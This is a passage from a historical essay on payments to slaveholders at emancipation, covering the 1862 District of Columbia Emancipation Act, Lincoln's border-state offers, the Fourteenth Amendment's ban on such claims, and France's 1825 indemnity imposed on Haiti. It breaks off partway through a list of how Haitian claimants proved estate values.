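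Much of the Dutch treasury's money came from other coerced workers, on Java. From 1830 the colonial government there made villagers grow coffee, sugar and indigo for it at prices it fixed, and it sold the crops in Europe. In the 1850s the profits supplied nearly a third of the Dutch state's income. The treasury pooled its revenue, so individual compensation payments can't be traced to particular crop sales. But ministers had put off abolition for years partly because of the expense, and the profits from Java let the state pay for it without a new tax on Dutch voters. Javanese farmers, who had no vote and no connection with Suriname, bore a good part of the cost.

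In Puerto Rico, Spain charged the compensation of 35 million pesetas to the island's own budget, so the roughly 30,000 people it freed in 1873 helped to pay for it through their taxes. They also had to work under contract for three years. Beauvois adds that owners received money for the first three people they freed and land for any others, so a large slaveholder received land and labour as well as money.

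### Brazil's refusal

Brazil had about 1.5 million enslaved people, nearly twice as many as Britain had freed, when it passed its free-womb law in 1871. When a child born to an enslaved woman turned eight, the mother's owner could hand the child to the government for a bond worth 600 mil-réis or keep the child's labour until the age of twenty-one, and nearly all owners kept the labour.

Brazilian planters never received most of this labour. On 13 May 1888 parliament abolished slavery in a law of two short articles, which gave owners no money and required no further service from anyone. The oldest children covered by the 1871 law were then sixteen. In the Pennsylvania example above, an owner who lost a servant at sixteen would still be £21 out of pocket. Brazilian planters had paid to raise these children and lost the years of work that would have repaid them, a loss that abolition had hardly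 caused owners in Philadelphia.

The Brazilian government could refuse to pay because the planters had little left to be compensated for. Deaths, private grants of freedom and earlier laws had cut the number of enslaved people to about 720,000 by 1887. In the following months thousands walked off the coffee plantations of São Paulo, and army officers asked not to be sent after them. Many planters there freed their remaining workers, hoping to keep them for the harvest, and recruited Italian immigrants. Brazil is therefore good evidence that a state could abolish slavery without payment once slavery was collapsing, but much weaker evidence that Parliament could have done so in 1833, when planters had a firmer hold on their workers.

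Former owners kept asking for compensation. In 1890 Ruy Barbosa, finance minister of Brazil's new republic, turned down one request, saying it would be fairer to compensate the former slaves if the treasury could find the money. The treasury never paid the former slaves. That December he ordered officials to burn its records of slavery, including registers that named the enslaved, partly to deprive former owners of evidence for a claim.

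## The United States: payment in Washington in 1862, then a constitutional ban

Slaveholders in the United States could cite the Fifth Amendment to claim compensation. It says, "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." The Supreme Court held in *Barron v. Baltimore* (1833) that this rule bound only the federal government, so it did not require a state that abolished slavery to compensate slaveholders.

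The Constitution gives Congress exclusive power to make laws for the District of Columbia, and in 1800 Congress kept Maryland's slave law in force there. Antislavery petitioners concentrated on the District because the objection that slavery was a matter for the states did not apply there. But Washington slaveholders could invoke the Fifth Amendment directly against any law that freed the people they held.

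The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to deprive any "person" of liberty without due process of law. Because the Constitution refers to enslaved people as persons, some abolitionists concluded that slavery was unlawful wherever Congress governed, and that ending it there took no one's property. But in *Dred Scott* (1857), Chief Justice Taney had used the same clause to protect slaveholders. Under that decision, owners in the District had about as strong a legal claim to payment as slaveholders anywhere ever had.

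In January 1849, during his single term in the House of Representatives, Abraham Lincoln drafted a plan to end slavery in the District of Columbia gradually and pay owners who agreed to it. He withdrew it when he found no support in Congress. *Emancipation in the District of Columbia*, an essay from the University of Nebraska research project Civil War Washington, notes that the bill Congress took up in December 1861 resembled Lincoln's plan in compensating owners, but was immediate and compulsory.

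### The Act of 16 April 1862

By December 1861 eleven states had seceded and nearly all their members had left Congress. Senator Henry Wilson of Massachusetts introduced a bill to free everyone enslaved in the District of Columbia at once and to pay their owners. He included the payment to win over Democrats and conservative Republicans, especially members from the border states, the slave states that had stayed in the Union. Samuel Pomeroy of Kansas wanted to compensate the enslaved instead, because the government had tolerated and supported slavery for so long. Charles Sumner of Massachusetts called the payment a ransom that was unjust but would get the bill a majority.

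The Senate passed the bill by 29 votes to 14 and the House by 92 to 38. The bill would have failed if eight of the senators who voted for it had changed sides, so Sumner may well have been right that it needed to include compensation for slaveholders to pass.

Lincoln signed the *District of Columbia Emancipation Act* on 16 April 1862. Its first section, as reproduced by Teaching American History, immediately freed everyone enslaved in the District, with no apprenticeship or other period of service. Most of the remaining sections deal with money.

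- Owners had ninety days to petition. They had to swear allegiance to the United States and declare that they had neither fought for the rebellion nor given it aid or comfort.
- Three commissioners, all residents of the District, would decide which claims were valid and how much each was worth. They could pay nothing for people brought into the District after the Act passed, or for claims that came from a supporter of the rebellion.
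- The total paid could not exceed $300 for each person lawfully held.
- Congress set aside $1 million for the owners and the commission's expenses. It added $100,000 for Black residents who wanted to emigrate to Haiti, Liberia or another country, at no more than $100 each.

The Act limited the average payment to $300 per enslaved person, so the commissioners could pay an owner $700 for a carpenter if they paid other owners much less for infants and old people. Summaries of the Act, including the U.S. National Archives' *The District of Columbia Emancipation Act*, often mistakenly describe $300 as the most an owner could receive for one person.

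The only public money offered to freed people was the $100 for leaving the country, and some suspected they would be forced to go. Alice Addison fled to Maryland with her two daughters and three grandchildren three days before Lincoln signed the Act. Davis (2010) recounts in *Slavery and Emancipation in the Nation's Capital* that they expected the government to deport them to Africa. They returned in September to register their freedom, and their former owners appeared with them before the commissioners to ask for compensation.

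Congress avoided calling enslaved people property in the Act. It instead described slaveholders as having a "claim to service or labor", much as Parliament in 1833 had described British slaveholders as entitled to the services of their slaves. With this wording, members who denied that anyone could own a person could more easily vote for compensation.

The loyalty oath is hard to reconcile with the entitlement argument, because a government that takes a farmer's field for a fort must pay him for it regardless of his loyalty. Congress was paying people whose support it wanted in a war, which is closer to the price argument. In practice the commissioners applied the test leniently. They turned owners away only for overtly helping the rebellion, not for sympathizing with secession or living in the Confederacy.

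### Pricing people who were already free

Lincoln chose Daniel Goodloe to chair the commission. Goodloe was a North Carolina abolitionist who had published a pamphlet in favour of compensated emancipation. The commissioners had no local prices to work from, because Congress had banned the slave trade in the District in 1850 and the war had since ruined the market in the surrounding states. They hired Bernard Campbell, a slave dealer who kept a private jail in Baltimore and had not bought anyone since May 1861.

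Mitchell's 1960s article *I Held George Washington's Horse* describes the hearings at City Hall that summer. Owners brought in the people they had held, who had been legally free since April, and Campbell examined between fifty and a hundred of them a day in front of a crowd. He looked each person over, asked about age, health and work, and in doubtful cases inspected their teeth. The commissioners checked ages by asking older people which public events they remembered, and one man answered that he had held George Washington's horse. Owners nearly always said the people were in perfect health, but the people themselves described their fits and ruptures in detail.

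Campbell stayed until the end of August, when a nearby battle interrupted the hearings, and Goodloe did the remaining valuations himself. The commission paid Campbell $500. Goodloe told the Treasury secretary that the commission could not have made fair awards "without the aid of such a man".

The commissioners valued enslaved people at the prices of 1860, before the war. Their valuations ranged from $25 for a two-month-old baby to $1,800 for a blacksmith, and totalled about $2,074,000. They had roughly $905,000 to distribute, so they paid 43.8 per cent of each valuation. British owners had received almost the same share in money, but they also got several years of unpaid labour.

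Whether 43.8 per cent of the appraised value was too little depends on which date's prices are used. In November 1861 a Georgetown merchant bought a thirteen-year-old girl from a friend in Maryland for $225. The commissioners valued her at $900 the next summer, and 43.8 per cent of that is $394. The merchant made $169 when Congress freed her, in addition to the value of her work. Courts normally value property as of the day the government takes it, and by that standard the payments were probably generous. One Washington newspaper wrote at the time that $300 was far more than the average enslaved person would sell for. An owner who had bought in 1859 lost money, but Mitchell found no sign that any owner took an appeal to court.

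### Charles Homiller's petition

Unlike the British return, the Washington form recorded each enslaved person's name, age and description, so historians can identify the people covered by a claim.

*Petition of Charles Homiller, 8 July 1862* claimed compensation for twelve people: six named Etchison, five named Hawkins, and Kate Jackson. Homiller was a master butcher who lived in Georgetown and kept a shop in Washington's Centre Market. He had bought Mary Ann Hawkins when she was three or four. By 1862 she was twenty-six and had children, whom he also owned. Early in 1861, as Abraham Lincoln prepared to take office, she had a son and named him Abraham Lincoln Hawkins.

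Civil War Washington's *Mining the Compensated Emancipation Petitions* quotes Homiller's descriptions of Mary Ann as a "good, thorough house servant" and of Abraham as "healthy & sound", two feet two inches tall, with a "pleasant face".

Homiller asked for $8,350 and received $3,263, including $394 for Mary Ann and $43 for her son Abraham. The commissioners paid 43.8 per cent of their valuation, so they must have valued the twelve enslaved people at about $7,450, almost nine-tenths of Homiller's figure, with Mary Ann at $900 and Abraham at about $100. The Hawkins family received no money, and historians have found no later trace of them.

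Other owners wrote similar descriptions to raise the price. The sculptor Clark Mills asked $1,500 for Philip Reid, a foundry worker whom he called "smart in mind". While casting the bronze statue for the Capitol dome, Mills gave up trying to take the plaster model apart, and Reid worked out how to do it. Mills received $350 for him. Ann Bisco, a widow who lived on the wages of the people she hired out, received $6,548 for thirty-two people. The largest award, $17,772, went to George Washington Young, a gentleman farmer who had held sixty-nine people.

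### Counting the petitions

Published accounts of the Act give different totals, mostly because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 966 | Petitions from owners under the April Act, covering 3,100 people |
| 909 | Petitions that the commissioners approved in full, or 94 per cent |
| 930 | Petitions that they approved in full or in part |
| 2,989 | People for whom owners received money |
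| 111 | People for whom owners asked for money and received none |
| 161 or 166 | Further petitions under the Act of July 1862 |
| 3,185 | Enslaved people in the District at the census of 1860 |

Mitchell counts 909 straightforward petitions and 57 doubtful ones. The National Archives lists 930 as approved at least in part, so 21 of the doubtful petitions must have partly or wholly succeeded and 36 failed. Civil War Washington gives 2,981 people instead of 2,989, but 2,989 adds up to 3,100 with the other 111, whom it describes as too young, too old or too infirm to have a price.

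The average, $905,000 divided by 2,989, is $303, slightly over the legal limit. But the limit applied to everyone lawfully held, so the commissioners could presumably count people they had valued at nothing. After paying the owners and their own expenses, they returned $79,832 of the original $1 million to the Treasury.

Some owners certainly hurried enslaved people out of the District in the spring of 1862, before the Act took effect, as was rumoured at the time. According to one account, repeated on Wikipedia, owners sold nearly 2,000 people away. That is difficult to believe, because the census counted 3,185 enslaved people in the District in 1860 and owners claimed compensation for 3,100 two years later.

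### The Act of 12 July 1862

More than 150 owners never petitioned. Some were openly disloyal, and others lived in Maryland and had hired people out in the city. The people they held were free under the April Act but had no certificate to prove it, and Black Washingtonians without papers had long risked jail or sale.

In a supplementary Act of 12 July, the U.S. Congress allowed people whose owners had failed to file the statement to file it themselves, for a fee of fifty cents. The Act also freed anyone enslaved in any state who had worked in the District with their owner's consent since 16 April. Its last section barred every court in the District from excluding witnesses "on account of color". In April, Sumner had already won the same right for witnesses before the commissioners, by 26 votes to 10, according to Civil War Encyclopedia's *Antislavery Measures of the 37th and 38th Congresses*.

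*Petition of Charity Ann Mockabee, 1 August 1862* states that she was twenty-five and had lived in Washington with the consent of her owner, Nathan Cook of Maryland. She signed it with a cross. Philip Meredith, a waiter with a wife and eight children, petitioned as a slave of Robert E. Lee, who was by then commanding a Confederate army. Lee's former agent testified that Lee had long known where Meredith was living. The commissioners freed Meredith and paid Lee nothing.

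The board, which Congress had created to free people, refused 22 of the 166 petitions in Civil War Washington's count. One was Elizabeth Johnson's. Two Black witnesses swore that she had lived in the city for years, including her niece, who won her own freedom with Johnson's help. But neither could show that Johnson's owner, Caroline Noland of Maryland, had agreed to let her live there. The board's power to free Johnson depended on that permission, and Noland took her back into slavery.

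The successful petitioners received a certificate but no money. Their owners usually received no money either, so Congress was already freeing some people without compensating anyone.

### Buying a wife and then selling her to the government

Some of the owners who petitioned were Black men who had bought their own relatives. In *Petition of Gabriel Coakley, 20 May 1862*, Coakley claimed $3,300 for his wife Mary, their six children, and Ann Coakley, a thirty-nine-year-old woman he had bought for one dollar in 1857.

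The deeds attached to the petition show how Coakley came to own his wife and children. In 1850 he and two other men bought Mary from a Maryland planter for $150 in cash and $350 in promissory notes. He married her, and their children were born enslaved because she was. The other buyers did not sign over their shares in her until December 1861, so he could hardly have freed her by himself before then. If he had died in debt, his creditors could have claimed his family.

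To be paid, Coakley had to describe his family as an owner would. He called his children servants and certified that they had no defect "to depreciate their value". He wrote that Mary did all his cooking, washing and ironing.

Mitchell writes that the commissioners disqualified two Black men who claimed compensation for their wives and children, but Coakley seems to have fared better. The Wikipedia article gives his payment as $1,489.20. That is exactly 43.8 per cent of $3,400, so the commissioners apparently valued his family at $100 more than he had asked. The commissioners' printed report marks some owners as "colored", according to Old World Auctions' description of a copy.

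Coakley received nearly three times what he had paid. He had the best moral claim of all the owners at City Hall, because someone who pays a kidnapper to release his wife has a much stronger case for public money than the kidnapper does. But the commissioners could not take this into account, since the Act required them to ask only whether his title was good and what the people he owned were worth.

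### Lincoln's offers to the border states

Paying slaveholders in Washington was a small trial of what Lincoln wanted to do in the border states, which held more than 400,000 enslaved people and might still join the Confederacy. He had started in November 1861 with Delaware, the smallest of them, which had 1,798. He drafted a bill for its legislature under which the federal government would pay the state $719,200 in bonds, or $400 per enslaved person, for gradual abolition. The bill's supporters found that they lacked a majority and never introduced it.

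In March 1862 Lincoln asked Congress to promise money to any state that adopted gradual abolition, and Congress passed a resolution to that effect in April. He defended the cost in a letter to Senator James McDougall of California. At $400 a head, paying for the 432,622 people enslaved in Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri and the District would cost $173 million. The war was costing about $2 million a day, so this was about the cost of 87 days of fighting. Lincoln argued that the purchase would pay for itself if the Confederates lost hope of gaining the border states and gave up 87 days sooner.

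On 12 July, the day he signed the supplementary Act, Lincoln met the border states' congressmen and urged them to make "a decision at once to emancipate gradually". He warned that if they refused, the war would wear slavery away and they would have "nothing valuable in lieu of it". Most of them refused.

The congressmen gave several reasons for refusing. Congress had passed a resolution but voted no money, and they doubted it ever would. They thought the Treasury could not afford the scheme during a war, and that each state should settle the matter of slavery for itself. Many of their voters also feared what would happen when large numbers of Black people became free and claimed equal rights. Raising the offer from $300 to $400 would not have met any of these objections. An explanation based on price alone treats slavery only as an asset to its defenders, but these congressmen were also defending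 white control.

They were right to doubt Congress. Early in 1863 the House voted $10 million for Missouri, where opinion was moving towards abolition, and the Senate voted up to $20 million. The session ended before the two chambers could agree, so Missouri received no money.

Money seems to have had more effect in Maryland. From October 1863 the War Department offered loyal owners up to $300 for each enslaved man they freed after he enlisted in the army. In *Compensated Emancipation in Maryland during the Civil War* (Journal of the Civil War Era, 2025), the historian Amanda Laury Kleintop argues that this promise persuaded slaveholders to accept Black enlistment and then abolition. An army official reported that they were "glad of a last chance to receive some compensation" for property that the war had made worthless. In the spring of 1864, when Marylanders were about to elect a constitutional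 convention, a local politician asked the claims board to decide some cases quickly to help his side's candidates.

The War Department then paid twenty-five claims, worth $6,900, and stopped. That autumn Maryland voters approved a constitution that abolished slavery, by a majority of 375 out of almost 60,000. The margin was so small that the promise of money could have decided the result, but so could several other things, including the votes of soldiers in the field. The federal government never paid another $235,383 that its board had awarded. It spent $39,685 on salaries and offices to hear owners' claims, nearly six times what it paid owners in Maryland.

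Maryland had promised money of its own, and by 1869 it had paid 3,627 former owners $100 each. It also paid 3,409 formerly enslaved soldiers enlistment bounties totaling $317,450.

In 1864, Maryland slaveholders accepted the compensation that border-state congressmen had turned down in 1862, because by then they expected to lose the people they enslaved anyway. This complicates the price argument, since owners were cheapest to buy out when slavery was already collapsing, which was also when the government least needed their consent.

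### The cost of buying everyone's freedom

People have long argued that the country should have avoided the Civil War by buying out all its slaveholders. The American Interest's *A War Lost and Found* (2011) puts the South's losses at $5–8 billion and calculates that this could have freed every slave at market value and bought each family forty acres and a mule.

Goldin's *The Economics of Emancipation* (1973) supplied the figure that most such comparisons use. She compared abolition plans that governments had carried out with untried ones, including a purchase of everyone enslaved in the United States in 1860. Using New Orleans auction prices, adjusted for age, she valued the 3.95 million people at $2.7 billion, or about $680 each. Creative Loafing, a North Carolina weekly, notes that she conceded a workable scheme might have cost more.

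At 6 per cent, interest on $2.7 billion would have been $162 million a year, more than twice the federal government's entire spending in 1860, which was about $63 million. But a loan on this scale was at least possible, since the Union had borrowed about $2.7 billion by 1865 to fight the war, though in paper dollars that had lost much of their value.

The usual source for the cost of the war is Goldin and Lewis. San José State University has posted a table that breaks down their total in millions of 1860 dollars. They adjusted government spending by adding the wages that drafted men could have earned above their army pay and subtracting the extra pay that soldiers got for risking death, since deaths are a separate item in the table.

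| Cost, in millions of dollars | Union | Confederacy |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending, adjusted | 2,046 | 853 |
| Destroyed property | 0 | 1,487 |
| Soldiers killed | 955 | 684 |
| Soldiers wounded | 365 | 261 |
| Total (rounded) | 3,366 | 3,286 |

The two sides in the Civil War together lost about two and a half times Goldin's estimate of the cost of buying enslaved people's freedom. In hindsight, there was a price at which both sides could have been better off. For the country as a whole, the comparison understates the case for a purchase, because a purchase would have transferred money from taxpayers to slaveholders, whereas the war destroyed lives and property.

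The purchase looks much less attractive from the position of the people who would have had to agree to it. If Northern taxpayers had paid the whole $2.7 billion, they would have saved less than $700 million compared with what the war cost the Union. Nobody in 1861 knew what the war would cost. Many people on both sides expected the fighting to last a few months, and the purchase seemed absurdly expensive compared with the cost of a short war.

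The slaveholders would also have had to agree to sell. An auction price is what the most willing seller will accept for one person on one day, but a government trying to buy everyone would have had to satisfy owners who didn't want to sell, as most in the Deep South did not. The economic historian Roger Ransom estimates that the total value of enslaved people rose from about $300 million in 1805 to almost $3 billion in 1860, and it was still rising. The seceding states left the Union because voters had elected Lincoln, who wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories but had promised to leave it alone where it existed. People who fought over that limit were unlikely to accept $680 per person to end slavery altogether, especially when owners in Delaware, where slavery was nearly gone, had reached no deal at $400.

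The totals also rest on a low dollar value for each life. Voteview's *The Economic Costs of the Civil War* gives the traditional count of 360,000 Union and 258,000 Confederate dead. Dividing the cost of the killed by those numbers gives about $2,650 per man on each side. A higher value per life would raise the cost of the war. However, the table also counts no benefit from four million people becoming free in 1865. A purchase in 1860 would have freed them sooner, but the plans that American politicians proposed for the states were gradual. Under the constitutional amendment that Lincoln suggested in December 1862, a state could have taken until 1900 to end slavery.

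The comparison is good evidence that the war was a terrible way for the country to settle the question of slavery, but it does little to show that anyone rejected a better deal.

### Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment

Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 freed enslaved people in the rebel states under his war powers, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country in December 1865. Neither provided compensation for owners. Former owners argued that the government had taken their property for a public purpose and that the Fifth Amendment still required just compensation.

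Many of them tried to bring such claims. *Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment and Compensation for Emancipation of Slaves* (Blackman 2014) reports that Congress estimated the possible cost at between $1.6 billion and $2 billion, about half the value of all property in the South. Republicans could answer the legal argument, since the government may seize an enemy's property in war and a new amendment can override an old one. But loyal owners in Kentucky had never been enemies, and the Thirteenth Amendment did not mention payment. A later majority in Congress might also vote to pay owners. Southern members would soon be back, with more seats than before, because the census would now count each freed person as one inhabitant instead of three-fifths of one.

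Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids the United States or any state to pay Confederate debts or "any claim for the loss or emancipation of any slave", and declares them "illegal and void". During the debates, one Republican said that if the owners could bring the war dead back to life, "We will then pay for their slaves." Congress sent the amendment to the states in 1866, and they ratified it in July 1868.

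The ban makes no exception for loyal slaveholders. Marylanders who had taken the loyalty oath, freed their men for the army and received a federal award lost it like everyone else, and the state had to end its own payments too. Samuel Harrison, a Unionist slaveholder there, later wrote that the government had not kept faith with people like him. Whatever one thinks of his claim to own people, he had a point about the broken promise, because the government had offered him a stated sum to give something up and he had done so.

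Section 4 opens with a guarantee that nobody may question the validity of the public debt of the United States. Congress protected bondholders in the same section that denied slaveholders compensation. The men who drafted it evidently rejected the precedent argument and thought they could distinguish between a government bond and a person. They did not cancel private debts, so the Arkansas buyer in *Osborn v. Nicholson* still had to pay for a man whom the government had freed.

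### The demand for payment after 1868

Historians used to treat abolition without payment as largely settled once Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation. In *Counting the Cost of Freedom* (2025), Kleintop argues that it remained in doubt for years. White Southerners demanded federal money after the war for the people they had enslaved, and she traces section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment to their persistence. The War Department was still hearing border-state claims in 1867 and 1868, before the states ratified the amendment.

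In *Book Review*, an assessment of Kleintop's book, fellow Civil War historian Noyalas (2025) notes Kleintop's evidence that former owners kept seeking payment after the Constitution forbade it. Republicans used this to their advantage, warning voters for decades that Democrats, if elected, would undo the Fourteenth Amendment and compensate the slaveholders. In 1892 John H. Williamson, who had been enslaved in Georgia, ran for Congress on a proposal to reconcile the formerly enslaved and their former owners by paying both.

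Ex-Confederates later played down how much they had wanted compensation. They were promoting the Lost Cause, a version of the war in which the South had fought for states' rights rather than slavery, and their demands to be paid for the people they had enslaved contradicted it.

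## Haiti: the freed made to compensate those who had enslaved them

The defeated slaveholders of the American South never got the federal money they asked for, but those of Saint-Domingue, a French colony in the Caribbean, were paid by the people who had defeated them.

Saint-Domingue had more than 450,000 enslaved people when a general uprising began in August 1791. Two years later, with Spanish and British forces invading, French commissioners in the colony proclaimed emancipation, which the Convention in Paris extended to all French colonies in 1794. In 1802 Napoleon Bonaparte sent an army to restore slavery. It lost, and on 1 January 1804 the victors declared independence and renamed the country Haiti. The new state took over most of the plantations, and its constitution of 1805 barred white people from owning property there.

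The indemnity of 1825 came more than thirty years after emancipation. Unlike the other payments to slaveholders, it was paid entirely by the freed and their children. The freed in Puerto Rico would later help to compensate owners through their taxes, but they did not bear the whole sum.

### Haiti's own offers

No foreign government recognised Haiti in its first two decades. France insisted at the Congress of Vienna in 1815 that Saint-Domingue was still French, and the other powers traded with Haitians without sending ambassadors.

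By 1814 Haiti had split in two, and its rulers disagreed about paying. That year the French navy minister, Pierre-Victor Malouet, sent emissaries to get the colony back. Alexandre Pétion, president in the south, refused but said he might compensate the colonists for their land and buildings. He ruled out any payment for people because France itself had freed them, according to the French national library's essay *Haiti's independence debt. The slave as a unit of account (1794-1922)*.

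King Henry Christophe, who ruled the north, refused to pay anything. One of his ministers asked the British abolitionist Thomas Clarkson in a letter whether free Haitians should now "purchase their property and persons once again" from their former oppressors. Oosterlinck, Panizza and colleagues (2021), who quote the letter in *The Odious Haitian Independence Debt*, think Pétion was the first to suggest an indemnity. He cited the sale of Louisiana as a precedent.

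Christophe died in 1820, and Jean-Pierre Boyer, Pétion's successor, reunited the country. In 1821 Boyer offered to pay for recognition, and in 1824 he sent two envoys to France to negotiate. Some accounts say they could offer up to 100 million francs, others that Haiti never offered more than 80 million. The French turned them down.

### The ordinance of 17 April 1825

Charles X became king in September 1824, with strong support from royalists who wanted to undo the Revolution. He stopped negotiating and issued an ordinance, a royal order that needed no vote in parliament and no Haitian signature. It had three articles:

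1. Haiti's ports would be open to ships of all nations, but French ships and goods would pay only half the usual duties.
2. The "present inhabitants" would pay 150 million francs in five equal yearly instalments, starting on 31 December 1825, to compensate former colonists.
3. On these conditions, the king granted the inhabitants the full independence of their government.

The king called the country "the French part of Saint-Domingue" throughout. The Haitian foundation FOKAL points out that the name Haiti never appears.

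*Ordonnance du 17 avril 1825* (2003), an annex in the journal *Outre-Mers*, shows how the 150 million francs was calculated. In 1789 the colonists' estates had brought in 48.8 million francs from sugar, 70.3 million from coffee, and 25.5 million from cotton, indigo and other crops. Officials added 5 million for property in the towns and rounded up the total, which they took to be a tenth of the value of all the colonists' property. Haitians therefore had to pay the equivalent of a full year's harvest from when they or their parents were enslaved.

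The table comes from an 1826 law, a year after the ordinance, so officials may have used it to justify a number the king had already chosen. Nobody in Paris had worked out what Haiti could pay, and the historian Jean-François Brière, cited in the 2022 published version of *The Odious Haitian Independence Debt*, considers the sum arbitrary.

### Why Boyer accepted

The Baron de Mackau brought the ordinance to Port-au-Prince on 3 July 1825. Fourteen warships with 528 cannon backed him, ready to blockade the ports if Boyer refused. Boyer objected at first, then accepted on 8 July. The Haitian Senate registered the ordinance three days later.

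The threat was serious. Haiti's government depended on duties from foreign trade, chiefly in coffee, so a blockade would have cut off its income within weeks. Haitians also had reason to fear reconquest and the return of slavery, which French officials had been planning for two decades, according to The Nation's *What the French Really Owe Haiti*.

Boyer also expected to gain from the deal. He hoped to strengthen national unity and secure the ownership of estates confiscated from the colonists, according to *La double dette d'Haïti (1825-2025)*, a historians' report for France's Foundation for the Memory of Slavery (Ackermann-Koenigs, Bessone and colleagues, 2025). If France gave up its claim and the colonists took their money, the new landholders could stop worrying that the old owners would return. Recognition would also end Haiti's isolation. Britain, Prussia and the Netherlands recognised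 it soon afterwards, though the United States waited until 1862.

Boyer probably did not expect to pay the full 150 million. Mackau had hinted that France might adjust the terms, and Boyer asked for a smaller indemnity and a proper commercial treaty when he accepted, but he had no written promise of either.

### Borrowing 30 million and receiving 24

The first instalment was 30 million francs, about as much as Haiti had earned from all its exports in 1823. Boyer sent envoys to Paris to borrow the money. Lenders outside France were also interested, and accounts differ on whether France insisted on a French loan or Boyer chose one to please the French government.

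Haiti's envoys hoped to sell bonds at 90 per cent of their face value. Three groups of bankers bid no more than 76 per cent, and a fourth took the loan at 80. For each bond, Haiti received 800 francs and promised to repay 1,000 within twenty-five years, with 60 francs of interest a year until then. On the whole loan, it received 24 million francs and owed 30 million, plus 1.8 million a year in interest. That interest was 6 per cent of the face value but 7.5 per cent of the money Haiti received.

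Only part of the missing 6 million francs can have been the bankers' commission, although The New York Times describes the whole sum that way in notes to its data on Haiti's payments. The bonds opened on the Paris exchange at 840 francs, according to the University of Manchester's *Defending the Haitian Debt*, so a banker who had bought one for 800 francs and sold it straight away made 40 francs. The investor who bought it would gain the other 160 francs if Haiti ever repaid the bond's full value of 1,000 francs.

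Haiti raised most of the remaining 6 million francs from its own treasury and shipped the coins to Brest, but it was still 700,000 francs short of the first instalment. It now owed the rest of the indemnity to France and the loan to bondholders, a combination historians call the double debt.

### Default and the treaty of 1838

Haiti missed the second instalment and could not keep up the interest on the loan, in large part because the price of coffee fell as Brazil grew more. A hundred pounds of coffee sold for 290 francs in 1821, 140 in 1825 and 85 in 1830. Haiti had also lost half its duties on French trade.

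The bonds fell to 200 francs. Jacques Laffitte, the banker who had taken over the loan, did better than most holders. In 1833 he persuaded Haiti to redeem a thousand of his bonds at full face value, receiving a million francs for bonds with a market value of about 270,000. As a minister in 1830, he had used 4 million francs of French public money to honour a guarantee on the loan, which the government had given without legal authority.

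Haitian officials called the indemnity a "political" debt, but they called the loan a debt of honour because they had asked investors for the money. After a revolution in Paris overthrew Charles X in 1830, Boyer asked the new king, Louis-Philippe, to cancel the rest of the indemnity. Louis-Philippe refused, but after years without payment he sent officials to examine Haiti's finances.

France and Haiti signed a treaty on 12 February 1838 that cut the outstanding 120 million francs to 60 million, payable over thirty years. This reduced the whole indemnity to 90 million. France also recognised Haiti as a free, sovereign and independent state, this time without making recognition depend on payment. The Miami Herald's *France forced Haiti to pay for independence* (2025) recounts that twelve French warships had come with the negotiators. In 1839 the bondholders gave up a decade of unpaid interest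 and accepted a rate of 3 per cent from then on.

Haiti struggled to make even the reduced payments. It defaulted again in 1843, after a revolt drove Boyer into exile, and the French consul threatened to annex its ports. From 1847 France took its payments directly from Haiti's export revenue, and under Napoleon III it placed its own agents in the customs service at Port-au-Prince. An agreement of 1870 merged the two debts and added late fees. In 1875 Haiti took out another loan in Paris, with a face value of 36 million francs, partly to finish paying the indemnity, but most of the money went elsewhere.

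### When the debt ended

Writers give dates from 1878 to 1947 for the end of the payments, mostly because they are following different debts.

| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| 1878 | Payments on the indemnity |
| 1888 | Payments on the loan of 1825, including late fees |
| 1893 | A dispute over the loan, when the French state bank in charge of the money admitted that Haiti had paid |
| 1922 | Payments on the loan of 1875 |
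| 1947 | Payments on the later loans that had replaced earlier ones |

The double debt ended in 1888, but other sources give earlier dates. In *Proposition de loi visant à abroger les textes coloniaux*, the French senators Lurel, Kanner and colleagues (2025) put the end in 1883. *A Debt of Dishonor* (Oosterlinck, Panizza and colleagues, 2022) cites a newspaper for a French foreign ministry spokesman's statement in 2004 that the case had been closed since 1885. Neither date matches a final payment in the records that The New York Times assembled.

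UN News' *How Haiti paid for its freedom* (2025) uses the date of 1947, when Haiti finished repaying its American lenders, but only some of that debt came from the indemnity. Haiti had sold bonds in the United States in the 1920s, during the American occupation, to pay off its French loan and the National City Bank of New York. As with Britain's bond of 2015, the borrowing also covered unrelated debts, including 50 million francs that Haiti borrowed in the 1890s after the coffee market collapsed.

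The French state bank, the Caisse des dépôts et consignations, received slightly more money from Haiti than claimants collected. It gave the French treasury about 2 million francs of the surplus in 1908 and the last 13,000 in 1924.

### Who received the money

A law of 30 April 1826 set out how France would divide the indemnity. People could claim if they or their families had lost property in Saint-Domingue and no longer owned any there. Eligible claimants included free people of colour who had stayed loyal to France. The French state made no claim for the land it had owned.

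A commission of former colonists and men close to the king examined nearly 20,000 claims over eight years and, according to Ackermann-Koenigs and colleagues, approved 12,000. The BnF counts about 8,000 former colonists or their heirs who eventually received money. The totals may differ because one person could inherit several claims.

Each successful claimant was to receive a tenth of the property's 1789 value, in instalments as the money came from Haiti. The treaty of 1838 cut this to 6 per cent. A family whose estate was worth a million francs in 1789 could expect 100,000 francs under the original terms, or 60,000 under the treaty, less whatever it owed to creditors and lawyers. Most families had much smaller claims, and the money did little more than occasionally top up their income.

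Some of the claimants were powerful. The historian Benoît Joachim, whom Ackermann-Koenigs and colleagues quote, found that they included heirs of the duc de Choiseul-Praslin and members of both houses of parliament. The comte de Vaublanc, a royalist politician born in the colony, received 109,190 francs. One beneficiary, the comte de Laborde, publicly called the indemnity exorbitant.

By 1840 most of the original colonists were dead. That year France introduced certificates that anyone could cash, even people with no connection to Saint-Domingue. Speculators bought them and traded them like ordinary bonds. Haitian farmers kept funding the payments for almost forty more years, and the money often went to investors who had bought certificates.

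### Whether France counted people

Charles X did not mention slaves in the ordinance, and official language referred to real estate, which has let historians and journalists disagree about what the money was for. Oosterlinck and colleagues write that the lost property was, most notably, the formerly enslaved Haitians themselves. The BnF describes the indemnity as compensation for land and buildings, but also shows how the value of enslaved people entered the calculation.

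Claimants could prove what an estate had been worth in three ways.

- They could produce a deed of sale or a lease. When an estate changed hands in Saint-Domingue, the enslaved workers made up between 30 and 60 per cent of the price, so the deed already included them.
- They could show what the estate had produced in a year. The commission then worked out its value from crops that enslaved people had grown.
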